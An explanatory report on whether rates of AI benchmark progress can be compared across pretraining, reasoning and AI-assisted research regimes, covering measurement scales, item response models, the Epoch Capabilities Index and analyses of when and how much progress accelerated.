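# Comparing rates of AI progress when the source of progress changes: benchmark gains per six months and the alternatives

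## What is being compared, and what has driven AI progress

People usually measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by how much test scores rise from one model to a later one. Dividing the gain by the time between the two models gives a rate, such as ten points in six months, which analysts use to judge whether AI is improving faster than it used to. Comparing these rates is difficult because AI companies have changed how they improve their models, especially since 2024. A point gained by one method may cost a different amount from a point gained by another, and may be useful for different things.

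The models being compared are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply. More recently, they have also operated software for users.

### Benchmarks, scores and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one example, SWE-bench, which tests software engineering. The model receives the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. The score is normally the percentage of tasks solved. It reflects both the model and how it is run, since the same model may score higher with more attempts, more time to reason or access to outside tools.

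A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates one model from another. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which covers subjects from history to genetics. When MMLU appeared in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, and random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. After that, scores rose slowly, to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Anyone who tracked only MMLU points per six months would have concluded that AI progress nearly stopped in 2023.

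Researchers respond to saturation by writing harder tests. MMLU's lead author co-wrote a successor, Humanity's Last Exam, in early 2025. When the test was released, the best model scored 13.4%. That score has no obvious relation to the 90% that models were scoring on MMLU at about the same time. The newer test is harder, but as Lee points out, it is difficult to say how much harder.

A model is released when a company makes it available to people outside the company. The company's own staff may have used it for some time before then. For example, Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output marks the date they gained access to the model Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release date. The frontier is the best score achieved by any model released up to a given date. On a chart, it stays flat until a better model is released, then rises to that model's score.

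"Ten points in six months" means that the frontier on one benchmark rose ten points between the start and end of a six-month window. The result can depend heavily on which window is chosen. Suppose the frontier stands at 50 on 1 January, a model scoring 60 comes out on 20 June, and a model scoring 70 follows on 10 July. The gain is ten points from 1 January to 30 June but twenty from 15 January to 15 July, so moving the window by two weeks doubles the measured rate.

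Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, warns in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that more frequent model releases can also look like faster progress. To check for this, it drew the frontier in several ways. One version included only the main numbered models from three large companies. Another replaced the staircase of record scores with straight lines from each record to the next.

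### Where improvements come from

Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage in making a language model. The network reads a vast amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to make similar errors less likely. Developers found that the average error falls in regular patterns, called scaling laws, as they increase the size of the network, the amount of text and the computation used for training (compute). They can also lower the error without spending more by improving the network's design or making the code more efficient. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) separates these improvements from others, such as the ability to handle longer inputs, that may help a model with its tasks without making it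 much better at predicting text.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, a checking program or a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. Companies first used the technique on language models mainly to make their answers more helpful and polite, guided by human preferences. Later they applied it on a large scale to problems whose answers a computer can check automatically, such as those in mathematics and programming. Each problem needs an environment, which consists of the task, the software the model works in, and a way to score the attempts. In May 2025 Redwood Research considered the supply of useful environments the main limit on this kind of training. It also left open whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model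 already had. If it mostly brings out existing abilities, the gains might run out fairly soon.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a model, as opposed to training it. It became important with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Such a model may write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps, and each token adds to the cost of the answer. A company pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every answer. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in cost per answer, and one model can score differently depending on how long its user lets it work. Part of a benchmark gain may therefore come from spending more on each question.

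AI-assisted research means that AI systems do some of the work of building their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides that work into six phases, taken from an Epoch AI classification: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, took on more of this work during 2026. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Anthropic similarly says that its models are good at carrying out well-specified experiments but still far behind skilled people at choosing goals.

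AI-assisted research improves models through the other sources of progress. An agent may help to find a better pretraining recipe, write new environments for reinforcement learning or make inference cheaper, and nobody can tell from the resulting model's score whether a person or an agent did the work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes research as a combination of labour, which supplies ideas and code, and compute, which tests them. Research needs both, so faster coding need not bring equally fast progress.

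### Three capability regimes

A capability regime is a period in which one source of improvement accounts for most capability gains. Recent AI history divides roughly into three.

| Regime | Approximate dates | Main source of gains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining scale | Until 2024 | Larger networks, more text and more training compute |
| Reasoning models | From September 2024 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and more inference compute |
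| AI share in research | From late 2025 | AI systems doing a growing part of research and engineering |

Earlier regimes continue after later ones begin. A reasoning model starts from a pretrained model, and the agents that now help with research were themselves trained with reinforcement learning.

September 2024 is when OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. Lee dates o1 to December, when the full version came out. Epoch AI finds a break in several capability trends at about this time, but calls the division between reasoning and other models "not a perfectly clean dichotomy". Within a few months companies had increased inference compute, made heavier use of reinforcement learning and begun to release models that write out their reasoning. Any of the three, or their combination, could have caused a change in the trend at that point.

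It is also unclear how much scaling up pretraining still helped. Two models of early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, had much larger pretraining runs than most of their rivals but did not seem dramatically better. That might mean that the returns to larger runs had fallen. Redwood Research suggests that GPT-4.5 may instead have lacked effective reinforcement learning, because a model that large is awkward to train this way. It attributes most of the improvement from o1 to its successor o3 to reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute. That improvement is hard to classify too, because if engineers had to build many new environments before they could use the compute, part of the gain came from data. Redwood Research doubts that such a large manual effort should count as better methods at all.

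The start of the third regime is the least certain of these dates. Anthropic places the arrival of coding agents, which write and edit whole files, in 2025, and by June 2026 it describes agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. OpenAI says that its researchers' daily work changed substantially during 2026. One reason to choose late 2025 is the main comparison in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The earlier span is the baseline period, meaning that the later rate of progress is divided by the rate in that span. It begins before o1 and ends a year after it, so the baseline mixes two regimes.

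Whether the third regime fits the definition is also debatable. AI systems now do more of the research, but companies have given their researchers more compute at the same time, and Tadepalli argues that the extra compute explains a large part of the recent speed-up.

### Why the periods are short, and who relies on the rates

Six months is a convenient period for measuring AI progress because a year would cover several generations of models, and a month would often include no new frontier model. The number of releases in a given period has also changed as the source of progress has changed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, explains that advances in reasoning let the company release better models more often because new capabilities now require less training.

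Forecasters have another reason to prefer short periods, because they can check a prediction only once its date has passed. When Epoch AI compared mathematical curves as descriptions of AI progress, it fitted each curve to earlier data and measured how well it predicted later scores, with the next six months as the main test. A longer period would have been a harder test of foresight, but the data cover only a few years. People also use months as a unit of progress. For example, Todd describes one model as about six months of progress in only two months in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

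Safety rules are a third reason. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its required rounds of safety tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). Companies have since written rates of progress into their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for stronger precautions if AI research by AI systems doubles the pace of progress, and OpenAI's framework has a threshold at which a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

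*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies with frameworks similar to these company rules and traces their influence on laws in California, New York and the European Union. Governments also want to know how fast AI is progressing so that they can plan. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which surveys the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. In October 2025, a few months before it came out, its leaders wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly publication is too slow for the subject. The pace matters to investors too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock-market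 filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold.

### Comparable rates and useful work

Whether AI progress has sped up depends partly on whether rates can be compared when the source of progress changes. Suppose a larger pretraining run produced a ten-point gain in 2023 and longer reasoning produced another in 2025. We can call the gains equal only if a point means the same thing at both dates and we can account for the higher cost of each answer in 2025. Enforcing a safety threshold raises the same problem. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company has no measure for deciding when one generation of improvement is equivalent to another. Without such a measure, nobody can establish that a later generation took a fifth of the time.

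Benchmark gains also may not track the work that AI does in use. Benchmark tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check, whereas Lee observes that tasks at work depend on other tasks and other people, the goal may shift, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Transformer adds that developers sometimes tune their models for benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real applications. The alternative is to measure deployed work, the tasks that people or firms give AI for their own purposes.

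Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. A perfectly even scale of examination skill could show a steady rate of progress across all three regimes and still be a poor measure of what the models are worth to an employer. Deployed work could grow quickly in a year when frontier models hardly improved, because prices fell or because firms had learned how to use the models they already had.

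## When a benchmark gain can count as a unit of progress

Whether a benchmark point stands for the same amount of improvement at two dates depends on what kind of scale the scores form. This is a question for measurement theory, the study of what we can conclude from the numbers we assign to things.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale records only order. Finishing positions in a race, for example, show that the winner was faster than the runner-up, but not by how much. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so warming from 20 to 30 degrees is half as large a change as warming from 100 to 120. But zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, has equal intervals and a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

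| Scale | Example | Strongest claim it supports about AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Race positions | B is better than A |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | The gain from B to C was twice the gain from A to B |
| Ratio | Kelvin, seconds | B is twice as good as A |

A rate of progress is a difference in scores divided by a length of time. Progress has accelerated if a later gain was larger than an earlier gain over an equal period. Comparing these gains requires an interval scale but not a true zero, because the position of the zero drops out when we subtract one score from another. "Progress has doubled" therefore assumes less about the scale than "capability has doubled", though the two are easily confused. The claim that capability grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, also requires a true zero.

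Benchmark scores are already on a ratio scale if we only want to know how many tasks a model solved. A model that solves 20 tasks has solved twice as many as one that solves 10. But Lewis (2026) observes in *General capability* that people usually care about the ability behind the score, such as skill at mathematics or software engineering, rather than the score itself. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't say that pupil is 50% better.

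### How steady progress produces uneven gains

Suppose that a model's ability rises by one unit every six months, and that its score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. If ability starts two units below the difficulty, the scores over two years are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The gains are 15, 23, 23 and 15 points. An analyst who had only the scores would report that progress sped up by half after the first six months and slowed by a third in the last six, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

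A harder or easier benchmark would give a different impression of the same models:

| Months | Ability | Easy benchmark (difficulty −2) | Medium benchmark (difficulty 0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| 6 | −1 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 12 | 0 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 18 | 1 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 24 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

Gains shrink from 23 points to 3 on the easy benchmark, so progress appears to be slowing, but they grow from 3 points to 23 on the hard one, where it appears to be accelerating. MMLU scores flattened after 2023 for the same reason that gains shrink on the easy benchmark, even though AI progress had not stopped.

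The middle of the curve, between roughly 27% and 73%, is nearly straight, so gains on the same benchmark are more comparable there. But Epoch AI points out that models now pass through the middle of a benchmark very quickly. Analysts who switch to a harder test each time an old one saturates will also keep returning to the part of the curve where gains grow.

### The item response formula

If we knew that scores followed such a curve, we could work backwards from scores to ability. Designers of educational tests do this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate a person's ability to the chance of answering each question correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a close relative of it to AI. They use a model's average score on a whole benchmark where a school test would use answers to single questions. Their formula,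 which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model, is

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how sharply the score rises as capability increases. One extra unit of capability lifts a score from 50% to 88% if the slope is 2, but only to 62% if the slope is 0.5. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test with questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive to capability near that level, while a test with a wide mix is weakly sensitive across a wide range.

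The symbol σ is the link function, the assumed curve that converts the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. For the logistic curve, the reverse calculation is

C − D = (1/α) × ln(score/(1 − score)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the fraction is the odds of success on a task. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% is three.

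Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. The predictions stay the same if we add the same number to every C and D, or if we multiply every C and D by some number and divide every slope by it. GPT-5 scored about 2.7 on the original scale. It scores 150 on the current one because Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Rescaling is as harmless as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but because the zero is arbitrary, a model scoring 150 is not 15% more capable than one scoring 130. Differences can still be compared, and Ho and colleagues suggest measuring them against the difference between a familiar pair of models. They estimate that OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini was about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4.

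### How the link function sets the intervals

Whether two benchmark gains represent equal progress depends on the link function, the curve assumed to relate ability to score. If it is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, a rise from 50% to 60% equals a rise from 80% to 90% on the same benchmark. If it is logistic, the second gain is twice the first (0.81 units against 0.41 for a slope of 1), even though the models and their answers are the same.

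Ho and colleagues give two reasons for using an S-curve. First, they started from the idea that scores rise in proportion to capability except where a test is too easy or too hard, and smoothed the corners where the line flattens. Second, scores on many benchmarks follow a rough S-shape as training compute increases and as time passes. Neither reason is specific to the logistic curve. When they tried the straight line with cut-offs, it accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, according to their figures as quoted by Lewis.

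In principle, data could settle which curve to use, as they once did in chess. Rating officials replaced one curve with another because weaker players were beating stronger ones more often than the old curve predicted. The two curves differed mainly when one player was much better than the other. On AI benchmarks, the corresponding scores are those near 0% and 100%, which are the least reliable because lucky guesses and faulty questions heavily affect them.

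Lewis compares the choice of curve to the scoring of traditional IQ tests. Psychologists rank the test-takers and then assign scores that form a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because of this scoring method, not because anyone has found that they represent equal amounts of intelligence.

Lewis thinks swapping one reasonable curve for another is a fairly minor problem, because it would change the relative size of small gaps between neighbouring models but not the broad picture. Even replacing each model's ECI score with its rank, which discards the intervals entirely, gives ranks that correlate with the scores at about 0.97. That is reassuring about the general upward trend, but less so about acceleration. Measuring acceleration requires comparing the sizes of gaps, and even with a correlation this high,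 one part of the scale could be stretched relative to another.

He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% must count as the same gain as going from 88% to 95%, and the same equivalence must hold for coding, chess puzzles and science questions. There is no obvious reason why it should hold for all of them. Mokken scaling drops this assumption and requires only that a more able model never has a lower expected score. It is safer, but it can only rank models and can't measure how far apart they are.

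The shared shape also lets the formula distinguish a change in the models from a change in the tests. Suppose real progress is slowing while the questions in new benchmarks fall into ever narrower bands of difficulty. Each small improvement in the models would then produce a large jump in score. The formula can correct for this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but only if the assumed shape is right.

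### Lizka's objection to benchmark units

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) makes a simpler objection, which applies to ordinary scores as well as joined ones. Most benchmarks are a "grab-bag" of tasks, scored by the fraction a model completes. The designer's choices about which tasks to include and how to weight them stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. If many of the tasks are about equally difficult, a model that reaches that level will gain many points at once.

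The original three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, contained 300 problems, so a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. A new training method might have made models much better at mathematics in general, or the 60 problems might have been similar and models might have gained one missing skill needed for all of them. The score would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to look at which problems the model solved, and the benchmark is then used more as a collection of test cases than as a unit of measurement.

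Even the ranking of two models can be uncertain. In December 2025, Lizka noticed that one Gemini 3 model seemed to solve more of the problems in the three original tiers, while another solved more in the extra-difficult fourth tier. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems should get.

Lizka accepts some numerical measures. Some have units that exist outside the test: the length of task, in working time, that a model can finish, how much faster people work with AI than without it, or the profit an AI agent makes. Others use units from a particular activity, such as ratings in a game. A benchmark might also deserve some trust if its designers sampled its tasks according to a principle. Lizka's example is GDPval, which aims for a representative sample of knowledge work and has graders compare AI output with human output without knowing which is which.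 Ordinary benchmarks remain useful for rough rankings and for recording when a model first does something.

Lizka doubts that combining dozens of benchmarks cancels out their distortions, because the benchmarks are not independent. Their designers face similar pressures, including the need to write tests that separate the models currently on the market. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may amount to something like three pieces of evidence. The post is informal, and Lizka disclaims any real background in statistics or benchmarking, but the argument about task selection does not depend on technical results. Lizka does not know how distorted existing benchmarks are and would like to see attempts to find out.

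### Elo ratings and Rasch models

Lewis goes further and argues that no present measure gives an interval scale of AI capability. He describes two connections between a test score and the capability people care about. The first links the score to the trait that the test measures, such as a tendency to answer maths questions correctly. The second links that trait to the capability itself, such as being good at maths. Loose connections are enough to rank AI systems, but both must be almost exact to measure how far apart the systems are.

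Benchmark gains can sometimes count as units of progress. For example, a person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. A footballer's speed is just as easy to measure, but it is only loosely related to how good the footballer is. The value of a given gain also depends on the task. An autopilot may be useless until it eliminates nearly every error, whereas a system that makes scientific discoveries could be valuable even if it rarely succeeds.

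Elo ratings, which were developed for chess, are the best case for an interval scale of skill. The probability that player A beats player B is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)),

where S_A and S_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points gives about a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or masters. Equal differences in rating therefore stand for equal changes in the logarithm of the odds. The ratings are a transformed version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which each player has a strength and the odds of A beating B are the ratio of their strengths. That is a ratio scale. A player with no strength always loses, and one whose strength doubles has twice the odds against every opponent.

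We can treat a benchmark as an opponent too. A model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1, and a model that answers a third has odds of 1 to 2, so the better model is twice as strong in this sense. The Rasch model does essentially this for tests, using the same equation as Elo's apart from the units. It is the item response formula with the same slope for every question, so one extra unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on each question, easy or hard.

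Real benchmarks have different slopes, so one unit of capability adds different amounts on different benchmarks, and this property no longer holds. Researchers could perhaps recover it by assembling benchmarks with equal slopes. Lewis grants that this would produce a genuine interval scale, but says the scale would measure how well models answer benchmark questions. The pupils who scored 6 and 4 out of 10 have odds of 3 to 2 and 2 to 3 of answering a question correctly. The first pupil's odds are 2.25 times the second's, but calling the first pupil 2.25 times as good at maths is no more sensible than calling them 50% better.

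This objection is weaker in games, where being good mostly means winning, but it still applies. The best chess programs never lose to people, so judged strictly by the odds they are infinitely better, although part of the reason is that they avoid mistakes. When they play one another from the normal starting position they nearly always draw, so organisers have to start them from unbalanced positions to find out which is stronger.

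The second step is just as difficult for other measures with natural units. Researchers can measure exactly how well a model predicts text, just as psychologists can measure reaction time exactly, but halving a person's reaction time does not double their intelligence. Lewis considers money the least bad measure because it is directly connected to things people value.

### Tests that follow children through school

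Educational researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. They want to measure how quickly children's skills grow over several years of school, but no single test suits both a seven-year-old and a fifteen-year-old. They therefore place a series of increasingly difficult tests on one scale, which is called vertical scaling. Linking MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam through models tested on several benchmarks uses the same approach.

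Lewis reports that the results depend on the method of joining. With some methods the scale seems to compress at the higher levels, as if children's progress were slowing down, and with others it seems to expand, as if their progress were speeding up. Researchers have little evidence about which is right. The dispute about whether AI progress is slowing down or speeding up is almost the same, but the AI data are much worse. A test of human ability may draw on hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. The ECI covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

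### Comparisons that survive a change of scale

Some comparisons of rates are still valid despite these arguments. Suppose "true" capability is some function g of the index, and we know only that g rises whenever the index rises. Then the index ranks the models correctly. But we can rely on the ratio between two rates of progress only if g is a straight line, because then every gain is multiplied by the same number, which cancels when we divide one gain by another. If g is curved, each gain is multiplied by the average slope of g over that gain, and the ratio changes if those slopes differ.

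Take an index that stands at 100, rises to 105 after six months and reaches 115 after a year:

| Assumed measure of capability | Start | 6 months | 12 months | Second gain ÷ first gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The index itself | 100 | 105 | 115 | 2 |
| 1.8 × index + 32 | 212 | 221 | 239 | 2 |
| Doubles with every 5 points | 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Square root of points above 100 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 0.7 |

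All four rows put the three models in the same order, but the rate of progress doubled in two, rose sixfold in another and slowed in the last. The third row is realistic. When it launched the ECI, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Whether to measure progress by task length or its logarithm is a separate dispute, but the choice could turn a doubling of the rate into a much larger increase.

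Some statements about time hold on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. If one company's models pass a score of 140 a year after a rival's, relabelling that score does not change either date. Lizka counts such lags among the legitimate uses of benchmark data. Likewise, if two groups of models cover the same range of scores and one takes half as long, that group was faster on any such scale.

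The frontier passes each level only once. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, record-setting models without reasoning scored from about 126 (GPT-4) to 138 (GPT-4.5), while record-setting reasoning models scored from about 137 (o1-mini) to 162 (Claude Fable 5). The two ranges overlap by only about one point, so comparing the groups' speeds means comparing gains on almost entirely different parts of the scale. That comparison assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress on both parts.

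A sudden change in the trend is somewhat harder to attribute to the scale than a gradual one, because a smooth distortion in the scale would bend the trend line slowly. But a scale that joins several benchmarks may be distorted abruptly where one generation of benchmarks gives way to the next. Lewis suspects that this kind of distortion contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024.

### Epoch AI's reply and the case from forecasting

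Epoch AI treats its index as linear. It says that, in theory, a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, and a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. This claim about equal intervals is narrower than the one Lewis attacks, because it concerns impressiveness on benchmarks and not usefulness.

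One piece of evidence counts against treating a benchmark gain as a unit of progress. Lewis reports that Ho and colleagues estimated the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to be possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later change less noticeable, or that the data on older models were too sparse. Either explanation could be true. Lewis argues that the sizes of these gaps come from the modelling assumptions, so there was never a reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

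A stronger defence is based on prediction rather than impressiveness. Ho and colleagues gave their statistical model no information about release dates or training compute, yet the frontier it estimated was a roughly straight line over time. If past trends are straight on some scale, extending the line may predict what comes next. An analyst can convert the forecast back into an expected score on a particular benchmark, as Epoch AI does for three mathematics tests, and check it later. People used thermometers successfully before anyone had a theory of heat, and an index that forecasts well might deserve similar trust.

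The defence has some support. When Epoch AI tested which curves best predicted later results, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on three of its four measures. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* also argued that the index is more likely than the logarithm of task length to be linear, because it draws on more varied data. Varied data protects an index against the quirks of a single benchmark, but not against a mistake in the curve that all the benchmarks share.

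But good forecasts would not show that the intervals are equal. An analyst who used the square root of the index would see a curve where Epoch AI sees a line, and could extend that curve to make exactly the same predictions, so their success would not favour either scale. The straightness is also less independent of time than it first appears. An S-curve was chosen partly because scores tend to follow one over time. If a benchmark's scores follow a logistic curve over time, reversing that curve will produce a straight line, whatever the true pace of improvement.

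The forecasts are also weakest where the source of progress changes. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because of reasoning models. They chose that date as the hardest case. A forecaster can correct such an error by drawing a new line, but deciding whether progress became faster requires knowing whether the change in slope came from the models or from the measurement scale.

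Thermometer makers eventually settled a similar question. Mercury and alcohol do not expand in exactly the same way, so thermometers made with them disagreed, but only slightly, and the freezing and boiling points of water provided fixed marks. Physicists then developed a theory that defined temperature independently of any liquid. Lewis thinks AI researchers could follow the same path, though they start from a worse position. Of their main measures, the ECI rises in a roughly straight line while task length grows exponentially, and they have very few fixed marks for checking either one.

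## Indexes that join many benchmarks

According to Epoch AI, most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so few can measure models from more than one capability regime. Indexes such as the ECI avoid this problem by joining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number in the ECI at 41, somewhat fewer than Lewis's rough count.

### How the ECI links models from different years

The index can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link their tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 73% on a hard test, and a third model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Under the item response formula with a slope of 1 for both tests, the third model's capability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is three units more difficult. The old model's capability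 equals the easy test's difficulty, and the new model's is one unit above the hard test's, so the new model is four units more capable than the old one.

An error in the third model's scores directly affects that result. If its developer had tuned it for the hard benchmark, raising its score there to 50%, the estimated gap between the old and new models would shrink from four units to three. The real data contain many models linking the benchmarks, so random errors partly cancel, but errors in the same direction do not.

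Ho and colleagues explain that Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, and that many models have been tested on the same benchmarks. Other results come from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering scores, whereas the leaderboards and its own tests include unflattering ones too.

The ECI calculation estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian model that starts with broad assumptions about these values and narrows them to the ones that make the observed scores likely. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so that erratic tests have less influence. A model gets an ECI score only if at least four of its results are between 10% and 90%.

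The slopes vary a great deal. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, and a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and the same gain takes about 13 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best models would make that gain in eleven months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

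The calculation produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average, with error bars covering the middle 90% of values. The bars reflect uncertainty from noisy and missing scores, but not the possibility that the formula itself is wrong.

The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two anchor models have no error bars, and every other model's error bars describe its position relative to them. The 20-point gain between their releases in June 2024 and August 2025, about 18 points a year, is therefore true by definition. The data can only determine how progress in other periods compares with progress in this one.

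The error bars are wider for older models. In the September 2026 scores, the plausible range is three points wide for o3 (April 2025) and nine points wide, from 121 to 130, for GPT-4 (March 2023). Any claim that progress has accelerated since 2024 depends on a comparison with the 2023 rate, which is based on the least certain scores.

New results also change old scores, because Epoch AI refits all the scores together. In a version with data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026 they had 153.1 and 153.3, which reversed their order. Other joined indexes have the same problem. In September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points on its own index, six more than its predecessor. The company's page on the model lists 57, probably because the company has since revised the index. Subtracting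 a score in one edition from a score in another could therefore show a gain that comes only from changes to the index.

### Two ways of splitting the trend

Epoch AI first estimated the change in trend from 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that had set a record. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

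Two lines fitted better than one even after a penalty for added complexity. The data favoured two lines by roughly 6 to 1, and two lines fitted better in 80% to 90% of randomly resampled datasets, depending on the size of the penalty. The size and date of the change are much less certain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

The rate before April 2024 depends partly on a few very old scores. The frontier rose from 104 to 119 in the first three months of the data, partly because the earliest model in any dataset automatically sets a record. The frontier then took two years to gain another nine points. Epoch AI warns that its scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, though it says leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions.

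In a later analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI divided the models by type. The best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, improved by 6 points a year. The best reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, improved by 14 points a year. The analysis allowed a gap between the two trend lines. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at 132.6. Reasoning models therefore brought a jump of nearly five points, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate, as well as a faster rate of improvement.

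| | Split by date | Split by model type |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Record-setting models | 17 | 10 non-reasoning, 13 reasoning |
| Relation between the lines | Must meet on one date | Can overlap in time and differ in level |
| Slower rate | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Faster rate | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |

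The split by date measures how fast the best available model of any type improved, while the split by type measures how fast each kind of model improved. GPT-4.5, for example, came out ten months after the April 2024 break but counts towards the slower, non-reasoning line in the split by type. Epoch AI classed every new model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning line ends there and can't show how fast such models would have improved afterwards.

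The split by date puts the break five months before the first reasoning model came out, and the interval for the break ends before that release. This may be partly because the fitted lines have to meet at the break. The fit can't jump to o1's high score in December 2024, so the steeper line has to start rising earlier to reach it.

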